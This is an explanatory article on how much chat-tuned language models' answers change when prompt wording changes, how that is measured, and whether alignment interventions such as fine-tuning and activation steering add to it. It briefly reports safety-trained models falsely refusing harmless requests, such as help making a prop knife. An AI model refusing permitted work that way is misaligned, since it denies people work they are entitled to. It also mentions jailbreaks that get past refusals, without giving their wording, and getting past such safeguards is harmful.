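# Sensitivity of chat-tuned language models to prompt wording, and whether alignment interventions increase it

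## What prompt sensitivity is, and two ways an intervention could affect it

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or scores change when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning doesn't. For example, a model correctly answered the science question "Which of these objects is opaque?" with "A brick wall". When a program doubled some of the spaces between the words, the model's top answer became "Stained glass windows". *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper about a software library that makes such edits, lists this case and eleven others like it, all from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. The answer options stayed byte-for-byte identical, and a separate language model judged each edited question to mean the same as the original.

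Tran chose the twelve as illustrations, so they don't show how often answers flip. Across all 1,172 questions, doubled spaces lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.34 percentage points, but a small average drop can hide many flips. When Tran swapped in words that people often confuse ("off the following" for "of the following"), accuracy fell by less than one point even though around fifty answers changed on each model, because some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also measured losses under typos and similar edits for two large commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

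Developers turn language models into chat assistants by changing them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Any such change is an alignment intervention, whether developers train the model further or edit the numbers it computes while it runs. One concern is that these interventions make a model more sensitive to wording. This concern involves two claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

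### From prompt to next word

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers in other fields, explains that tokens can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one using the surrounding text. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), the input is "cat" and the candidates include "sleeps" and "jumps". A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

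The vectors inside the layers are called activations, or hidden states. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model that steering researchers often use, has 32 layers, and each token's vector contains 4,096 numbers.

A human reader skips over a doubled space, but it changes the tokens the model receives. In one of Tran's cases, the question went from seven tokens to nine. Different tokens produce different activations and so different probabilities, and when two options are nearly equally likely, a small shift may be enough to swap them. Writing "off" for "of" flipped an answer even though the question stayed at twenty tokens. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) bases its definition on this chain from tokens to activations to probabilities. It compares the (log) probability the model gives the same next token after two prompts with the same meaning, and traces the difference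 back to the gap between the two sets of activations.

A prompt template is the fixed text that goes around a question, such as "Question: … Answer:" or "Pick the correct option below". Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, formally defines it as a function that turns a raw example into an instruction and an expected response, so one dataset can have many templates. Chat models add a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template is rarely best or worst across all examples, so there is usually no single bad template that people could simply avoid. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example.

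### Which changes count as rewording

A meaning-preserving rewording changes words, punctuation, layout or spelling but leaves the task and its correct answer the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes the choice between bullet points and paragraphs, the order of worked examples in the prompt, and the choice between "Tell me" and "Please describe". Romanou and colleagues use a test that is easier to apply. An edit passes if it does not change the expected answer or remove information that someone would need to answer. They had a model judge samples of every edit type and three expert annotators check the riskiest types (typos, deleted small words, and words run together or split). Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

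Some edits fall between rewording a prompt and changing its meaning. Putting an urgent plea or a persona in front of a question adds no task content, yet the model that Tran used as a judge often classified the result as a changed message. Rewording an instruction can also change the task. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) has models decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. One training instruction asks whether the passage "answers the query", while another reserves the label "Relevant" for a clear, dedicated answer. A passage that half-answers the query could properly get a different label under each, so a model that changed its answer would just be following instructions. Choi screened the prompts for the sensitivity measurement by hand to exclude such added requirements. Without this screening, some of the measured sensitivity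 may come from models correctly following different instructions.

Deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, differ from ordinary rewording because they carry instructions of their own. Tran's library treats edits that add hidden instructions as out of scope for robustness tests, even when a human reader could not see them. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, also separate jailbreaks from small edits such as a trailing space, which alone changed more than 500 of 11,000 predictions. When they added popular jailbreaks to harmless labelling tasks on ChatGPT, two of the jailbreaks made around 90% of the responses invalid, mostly because the model gave a stock apology and refusal. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse those particular jailbreaks. If so, the large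 change in output was what the training was meant to produce.

### The interventions

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur in its training data. Developers turn it into a chat-tuned model in stages, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small open models, gives a typical order. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, which also teach it the chat template. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples cover many kinds of instruction.

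Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

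Safety training uses the same tools to make a model refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help making a realistic-looking prop knife for a play and is refused. This false refusal is clearly connected to wording, because the word "knife" is most of what the request shares with a dangerous one.

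All of these change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, which is fixed and has the same length as h, and α is a number that sets the strength and direction of the steering along v. The next layer receives h′ in place of h. When α = 0, h′ equals h.

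The vector v comes from contrasting examples. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the words "Love" and "Hate" separately through a model and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a strength setting and added it to the activations for a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with steering.

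One pair of words gives a noisy direction, so later researchers average over many pairs. Braun works with a method called contrastive activation addition. One of its questions offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun feeds the model the question twice, once with the letter of the impatient option filled in as the answer and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activations a at that letter. Over N such questions,

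v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ the one that does not. Braun used 250 questions per vector and added the result at layer 13. Since the two inputs differ in a single letter, the subtraction should cancel the topic and the phrasing and leave whatever separates an impatient choice from a patient one. It also leaves the difference between the letters themselves, which ought to average out if the impatient option is "A" about as often as "B".

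All this assumes that a model represents a behaviour as a direction in activation space, and that the direction is roughly the same in every context. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much better support for the claim that some features work this way than for the claim that all do. Braun calls the stronger claim "almost certainly false" for this type of model. This is a reason to worry about wording, because researchers compute v from one set of prompts in one format, and if the right direction changes with the format, v may push the wrong way.

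### Two claims, four measurements

The first claim is that an intervention works under some wordings of a prompt and fails or reverses under others. There is evidence of this for steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering's effectiveness can vary substantially across prompt templates.

The second claim is that an intervention adds sensitivity, meaning that the model's answers vary more with wording when the intervention is applied than when it is not. People easily infer this from the first claim. If steering works for one phrasing and not for another, it may have made the model brittle, but the observation does not establish this, because the model's answers may have varied just as much with wording before steering.

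To test the second claim a researcher needs four scores from one model:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | a | b |
| With the intervention | c | d |

Each column shows the effect of the intervention, which is c − a under the original wording and d − b under the new one. Each row shows prompt sensitivity, which is |b − a| without the intervention and |d − c| with it. Added sensitivity is the increase from the first row to the second, |d − c| − |b − a|.

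Both claims use the same four numbers, which are related by (d − b) − (c − a) = (d − c) − (b − a). The left side is the difference between the intervention's effects under the two wordings, and the right side is the change in the gap between wordings. If the intervention has the same effect under both wordings, the left side is zero, so the gap does not change. An intervention can therefore add sensitivity only if its effect differs with wording. However, an effect that differs with wording can also close an existing gap.

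Suppose a developer steers a model toward honesty and counts its honest answers to 100 questions, once under the original prompt and once under a reworded one.

| Invented scores out of 100 | Original wording | Reworded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| With steering | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Effect of steering | +19 | −1 | |

The first claim holds. Steering gains 19 points under the original prompt and nothing under the reworded one, so anyone who tested only the original would have overestimated its effect. The second claim does not hold, because the steered model is far less sensitive to wording than the unsteered one. The reworded prompt already drew honest answers without steering, and steering raised honesty under the original prompt to the same level.

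Now suppose the reworded prompt had scored 53 without steering and 55 with it. The effects of steering are +19 and +2, much as before, but steering now widens the gap between the prompts from 1 point to 16, so both claims hold. A researcher who saw only the two effects, +19 and something close to zero, could hardly tell these cases apart.

The bottom row of scores is not enough on its own either. Choi points out that low sensitivity in a fine-tuned model does not by itself show what the tuning changed. Choi's measure extends the design to any number of wordings. Sensitivity, S, is the standard deviation of a model's scores across a set of paraphrases, and the change after tuning is ΔS = S_post − S_pre. A positive ΔS means the model became more sensitive.

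With steering, it is easy to get results without the intervention for comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes in language models, the control is the run with steering strength α = 0. The model always outputs the most probable next token, so random sampling can't be mistaken for an effect of steering. Fine-tuning is harder to control for, because someone must have kept a copy of the model from before training. *Represented but misread* (2026) can follow OLMo 2 7B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning only because the model's developers released a copy after each stage. For many models, only the base and final versions are public, so comparing them measures the combined effect of all the training stages. Most commercial models have no public base version.

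Even a full table of average scores can mislead in two ways. First, a model steered until it refuses everything has no prompt sensitivity, so lower sensitivity is an improvement only if the scores hold up. Second, individual answers can flip while average scores stay level, as they did under Tran's confusable words. An intervention might therefore shift all the averages by the same amount and still increase the number of questions whose answer depends on the phrasing. Researchers can detect this only if they keep the answer to every question in all four cells.

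## How sensitivity to wording is measured

Suppose a model answers four questions under three wordings of the same prompt, with these invented results.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every question changes from right to wrong or back when the wording changes, but the bottom row shows no effect. This model would therefore be perfectly stable by some of the measures in use and about as unstable as possible by others.

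### Comparing average scores

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define spread as

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

where the pᵢ are equivalent prompt formats, D is the test set and m is a score, usually accuracy. In the example the spread is zero. Spread shows how far a published score could have moved if its authors had picked another format. It depends entirely on the two most extreme formats, and it can only grow as a researcher tries more of them. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task and describe the resulting spreads as a lower bound.

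The standard deviation uses every wording:

SD = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)²]

Here Aᵢ is accuracy under wording i and Ā is the average over all n wordings. Choi's S and the measure in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) are both of this kind. Adding wordings does not in itself increase the standard deviation, but the standard deviation can understate the effect of one very bad wording. If eleven wordings score 80% and a twelfth scores 20%, the spread is 60 points and the standard deviation is about 17. In the earlier example, both are zero.

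Hua and colleagues also check whether wording changes the order in which models rank. They rank the models under each template and average Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of templates, so an average of 1 means every template gives the same order.

### Following each question

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, take the lowest score on each question before they average:

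worst-prompt score = (1/M) Σ_q minᵢ s(q, pᵢ)

where M is the number of questions and s(q, pᵢ) is the score on question q under wording i. The model in the example gets 0%, and the matching best-prompt score is 100%. Cao and colleagues compared models' replies to user requests with replies from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as judge. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29% over eleven phrasings of each request. Its win rate was 9% with the worst phrasing of each request and 55% with the best. The 9% describes an imaginary user who hits on the worst of eleven phrasings every time. The measure also does not separate a request that goes badly under one phrasing from a request that goes badly under all of them.

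The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes:

flip rate = (questions with different answers under different wordings) / (all questions)

In the example, the flip rate is 50% between wordings 1 and 2, 100% between wordings 1 and 3, and 100% over all three. A flip rate therefore means little unless the study also gives the number of wordings. The rate also depends on what counts as a change. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that accuracy-based measures cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. A flip rate that only compares right with wrong has the same limitation.

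Accuracy also limits the flip rate. If a model answers N questions in K versions each, with average accuracy A, it gives N·K·(1 − A) wrong answers. Every flipped question has at least one wrong answer, because two different answers can't both be right. So the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), which is 20% for four versions at 95% accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the order of options in multiple-choice tests, divides the flip rate by this ceiling. Even where the ceiling had no effect, higher accuracy went with lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.88). An intervention that raises accuracy may therefore lower the flip rate without changing how the model handles wording.

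Accuracy is a much poorer guide to sensitivity among prompts for a single model and task. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), candidate prompts with similar accuracy for Llama 3 70B on a medical task had very different flip rates over three paraphrases.

PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), averages the gap between every pair of wordings on each question, and then averages over questions:

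S_q = Σ_{i<j} |s(q, pᵢ) − s(q, pⱼ)| / [n(n − 1)/2]

In the example, the results for each question differ in two of the three pairs of wordings, so the score is 0.67. Unlike the flip rate, the score distinguishes a question the model gets wrong under one wording from one it gets wrong under many. With twelve wordings, one wrong answer gives 11 differing pairs out of 66, a score of 0.17, and three wrong answers give 27, a score of 0.41. But the highest possible score depends on the number of wordings. For answers marked right or wrong, it is 1 with two wordings, 0.67 with three and 0.55 with twelve, so scores from studies with different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

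### Measures built on probabilities

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for tasks where a model sorts texts into C classes. For each text x they first average the model's predictions over Q rewordings, which gives a distribution p(y|x) over the classes y. Sensitivity is the entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum:

S(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C

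Sensitivity is 0 when every rewording gives the same class and 1 when the predictions are spread evenly across the classes. If the four invented questions were yes-or-no, each would have a 2:1 split and a sensitivity of 0.92.

Since the formula needs no correct answers, developers can use it to find the inputs in unlabelled data that are most sensitive to wording. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, and the most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. After they added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates count as numbers, sensitivity on the Hindenburg question fell from 0.67 to 0.08, and the model classified it correctly in 29 of 30 rewordings, up from 17. Much of the sensitivity probably arose because the original instructions didn't make clear which class dates belonged to.

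Their other measure, consistency, compares two texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

Errica and colleagues suggest that when sensitivity is above zero, high consistency means the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the class. This can be wrong, because the formula compares how often the model errs on each question but doesn't account for which wording caused the error. In the invented example, suppose the right answer to all four questions is "yes". Questions 1 and 4 each get one "yes" and two "no"s, so their consistency is a perfect 1, although no wording gets both of them right. Both measures work only for classification.

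POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, covers free text as well. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, and let yⱼ be the model's response to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. Then

ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log [P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ)]|

and POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset. Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when a reworded prompt replaces the prompt that produced it. If the model answers "Paris" to both of two wordings, but with probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other, ψ is 0.41 even though the answer never changed. Chatterjee and colleagues intend this, because they count a change in confidence as sensitivity.

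However, POSIX can rank models in the opposite order from a flip rate. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 under one wording and 0.49 and 0.51 under the other. Its answer flips, but ψ is only 0.04, a tenth of the value for the model that said "Paris" both times. POSIX also doesn't measure whether any answer is correct, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. The number of probabilities to compute grows with the square of the number of wordings, so an original prompt and 20 variants require 441 per question.

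### Separating wording from chance

Many models choose each token partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Over eleven wordings, a model that ignored the wording and got each question right half the time by chance would have a worst-prompt score of about 0.05%, a best-prompt score of 99.95% and a flip rate of 99.9%. This noise affects measures that follow each question much more than it affects averages. To account for it, researchers can run one unchanged prompt several times and measure how much the answers vary.

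Sometimes noise explains nearly all of the change in a model's answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as asking again in the same order. In other studies, the effect of wording is much larger than that of noise. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that rate a robot's progress on a task from images. It repeated 300 queries ten times each, and the ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats and 0.52 across paraphrases.

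*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, accounts for run-to-run variation. It takes the agreement between verdicts under reworded prompts and subtracts the agreement when the same prompt runs twice. A negative result means that rewording changes verdicts more than rerunning the prompt does. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether targeted changes to medical triage prompts shift the answers more than repeated sampling does, and then whether they shift them more than a harmless paraphrase does. Some effects passed only the first test, so general sensitivity to wording was enough to explain them.

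Repeats can greatly increase the number of runs. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), which tested commercial models with web search on shopping-style questions, used 6,000 runs for its baseline alone, with 30 repeats of each of 50 prompts under four model settings. Researchers can avoid repeats by making the model always pick its most probable token, as Hua and colleagues did. This works for a model on the researcher's own machine, but companies that host models don't always guarantee identical output.

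A study of an intervention needs to run the same prompts repeatedly, both with and without the intervention. The intervention might make answers to any fixed prompt more random, and without repeated runs this would look like added sensitivity to wording.

### Checking the wordings

Sclar and colleagues kept the meaning of prompts fixed by varying only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Researchers who paraphrase whole sentences have to check that the meaning has not changed. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then reviewed and corrected them by hand.

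*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each logically implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked the same thing. A few percent of bad pairs matters little when the answers to a third of the questions flip, but it could account for much of a 5% flip rate.

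The number of wordings needed depends on the measure. Errica and colleagues used 30 and found that more made no significant difference. Hua and colleagues used 12 and got closely matching results with over 100 on one benchmark. Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases sufficient. *ProSA* used only three variants on its two open-ended benchmarks because of the cost of the OpenAI models. Small sets are riskiest for spread and worst-prompt scores, since an untested wording may always be worse than any tested so far.

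### Is the sensitivity in the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the way researchers marked the answers. Software often marks multiple-choice tests by likelihood, taking the option the model gives the highest probability and ignoring what the model would have written. For free text, it often looks for an exact match or counts shared words. If the reference answer is "50 years", a model that writes "Fifty years" gets only half marks for shared words. A new template can therefore lower the score by changing the form of a correct answer.

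Hua and colleagues tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three open-ended ones (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA), and wrote twelve prompt templates for each benchmark with help from GPT-4o. They scored the answers both by the usual strict methods and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

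On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 under the judge. That can't be right, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 lie within about 0.025 of each other. They probably meant 0.017.) The standard deviation fell less for two older models, from 14 points to 2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 4 points to 1 for Mistral 7B.

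Model rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates. In each row, both methods cover the same models. The last column comes from a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, strict scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions right under some templates and wrong under others |
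|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | no strict method | 0.81 | 12% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended heavily on the template. Hua and colleagues' main figure of 0.90 for this benchmark includes the three commercial models, which strict scoring did not cover. On MATH, the judge made no difference because strict scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

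Hua and colleagues read the student marks as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. The last column seems to me the strongest evidence against that reading.

Overall, 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong under at least one template. As in the invented example, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed, but 7 of the 50 questions flipped.

Hua and colleagues' criticism of ranking options by probability also applies to earlier results. Sclar and colleagues used this kind of scoring when they found differences of up to 76 points between formats. Their spreads were even higher when they required an exact match. Tran's flips also record changes in the highest-ranked option, and the model might have written the same answer both times. But most of the models that Sclar and colleagues tested were base models, and Hua and colleagues tested only chat-tuned ones,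 so the size of the artifact in base models is unknown. If tuning changes the form in which a model tends to answer, likelihood scoring may distort the scores before and after tuning by different amounts, and the difference would look like a change in sensitivity.

Faghih and colleagues provide a better test because they controlled for most other explanations. They checked their paraphrases, always took the most probable token, and treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. They also reworded the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues mostly reworded the text around it. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' findings. Individual answers were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote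 over all the wordings. But the majority vote differed from the original result on 14% of the questions, and results conflicted across wordings on 30%.

Some of these changes are less serious than a switch between a right and a wrong answer. Faghih and colleagues mark each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that switches from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as changing. Qwen3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA right, yet its majority vote differed from its original result on 22% of the questions. Nearly all of those changes must be between wrong answers and no answer. They still matter to users, who would rather hear "I don't know" than something false.

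Using a model as judge can add instability. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o mini as judge instead of Gemini and got nearly the same averages. But the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points with Gemini as judge and half a point with GPT-4o mini. Comparing two open-ended replies is harder than matching an answer to a reference. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gave a judge doing such comparisons seven alternative sets of instructions. Total scores could stay close, but only 162 of 496 verdicts were the same under all seven. Changing the instructions altered more verdicts than rerunning the judge with the same instructions, though many of the changes were into or out of a tie.

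### Failures of format

A judge that scores only the final answer also misses format errors. Five of Hua and colleagues' twelve multiple-choice templates require a reply in a set form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". They instructed their judge to consider only the selected answer, so a model that ignored the required form would not be penalized. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a program that reads the model's output may fail if the form is wrong.

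*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured separately how rewording a prompt affects a model's answers and their format. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Each model ran three times on a base prompt and on each of three paraphrases. Qwen2.5 7B's replies contained usable JSON 98.6% of the time with the base prompt but only 31.2% of the time with the first paraphrase, although the model chose the same category 94% of the time. Repeated runs of the base prompt almost always agreed, so random variation can't explain the drop.

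Qwen2.5's failures may be partly due to the paraphrases dropping a small part of the instruction, though. The base prompt says that one field must be "a list" of three phrases. The first and third paraphrases, the two under which Qwen2.5 failed, say only that the field must contain three phrases. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the three phrases without making them a list.

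The share of Llama 3 8B's outputs that were usable JSON fell from 94.7% to 27.8% under the second paraphrase, which keeps the word "list", but its categories still matched those from the base prompt 92% of the time. A judge that checked only the category would have rated the model stable, and a strict parser would have counted most of its correct categories as failures. Reporting category and format results separately avoids both mistakes.

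## Experiments that reword the task and compare the answers

The most direct way to study prompt sensitivity is to give a finished model the same task in several wordings and compare the results. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023. The scores from 2023 and 2024 come from models that are long out of date, but later researchers reused many of the designs.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

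Sclar and colleagues gave six models 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the format of the prompts. Their best-known result, a 76-point accuracy gap between equivalent formats, came from Llama-2-13B on the task where its gap was widest. The median gap was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the only commercial chat model in the study, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. No format suited every model. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, a different format gave the trailing model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time.

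Salinas and Morstatter also turned questions into commands, such as "Select the best label" for "Which label is best?" This changed more than 900 of 11,000 predictions from a late-2023 version of ChatGPT, while adding a trailing space changed more than 500. Rewording the questions lowered average accuracy over the eleven tasks only from 79% to 78%, but accuracy at recognising jokes fell from 81% to 74% and accuracy at judging grammar rose from 83% to 85%. OpenAI hosted the model, so noise may account for some of the changes seen with the trailing space.

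Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested models on instructions phrased differently from those used in their instruction tuning. They had 36 graduate students in natural language processing write 319 new instructions for tasks from two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-bench Lite (a mixed set of language tasks), and compared these with instructions from the models' training sets. The unfamiliar phrasings lowered overall accuracy by 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. (Sun and colleagues report an average drop of over five points, but the overall figures in their table average 3.8.) The largest drops, of 14 and 16 points, occurred when two sizes of the Alpaca model sorted texts into several categories. On MMLU, where the students' instructions closely resembled the training ones, the drops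 were 2.2 points or less. In a further test on seven datasets, the model Flan-T5-XXL did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one.

Rewording can also change which model looks best. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and an annotator removed the faulty paraphrases, leaving around 200 per task. On 15 of the tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one task, a model came first of eleven under one instruction and ninth under another. But 200 paraphrases make about 20,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 examples, so chance probably produced some of the worst pairs. Part of the scoring also required an exact match, which Hua and colleagues blame for much apparent sensitivity.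 Changing "excludes" to "lacks" made one version of Flan-T5 do 28% worse on average and a larger version do 46% better.

Cao and colleagues compared how ChatGPT and six open models performed on the worst and best phrasing of each user request. Larger models had higher average win rates, but the gap between worst and best did not shrink. Noise probably accounts for part of the gap, as it does for any score based on the worst prompt.

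### Newer models

Romanou and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, on two commercial and six open models. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt.

| Model | Typos and other edits to words | Padding | Added personas, pleas or explanations | Paraphrase |
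|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the result for the worst edit of its kind, so groups with more edits tend to look worse. The commercial models are about a year old, and GPT-5 normally reasons more than it did in these tests. Even so, the results show that sensitivity to wording did not disappear with the weak models of 2023.

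A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even a swap of two neighbouring models counts as a change, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Edits such as split words or extra spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, so the ranking changed little. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models substantially, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

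Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts. The first arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the model answers the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The second part is 89% of the total in the previous section's invented example of four questions and three wordings. They found that it was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Their figures are upper limits, because they ran each model only once per prompt and so counted any randomness in its answers as sensitivity to wording.

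Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing factual questions gave conflicting results for GPT-4.1 on 30% of SimpleQA. They found a smaller but similar effect in arithmetic. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with the original wording and 93.6% by majority vote over all the wordings, but on 15% of the problems it was right under some wordings and wrong under others.

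Not every test finds an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model would protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Two judges checked each reworded prompt on four points, including whether it kept the meaning and really changed the wording, and 262 prompts passed. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living thing first. These rates cover the whole set, so opposite changes on individual prompts would cancel out, but the result shows that rewording does not always cause a large shift in the average.

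### Which changes matter most

In the table above, paraphrasing barely lowers the score of any model except GPT-5, while small edits to words lower every model's score by 6 to 9 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may make a question easier by rewording it in the standard phrasing that models handle well. A simpler explanation is that paraphrasing turns some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, so the score hardly changes. Faghih and colleagues found many offsetting changes of this kind.

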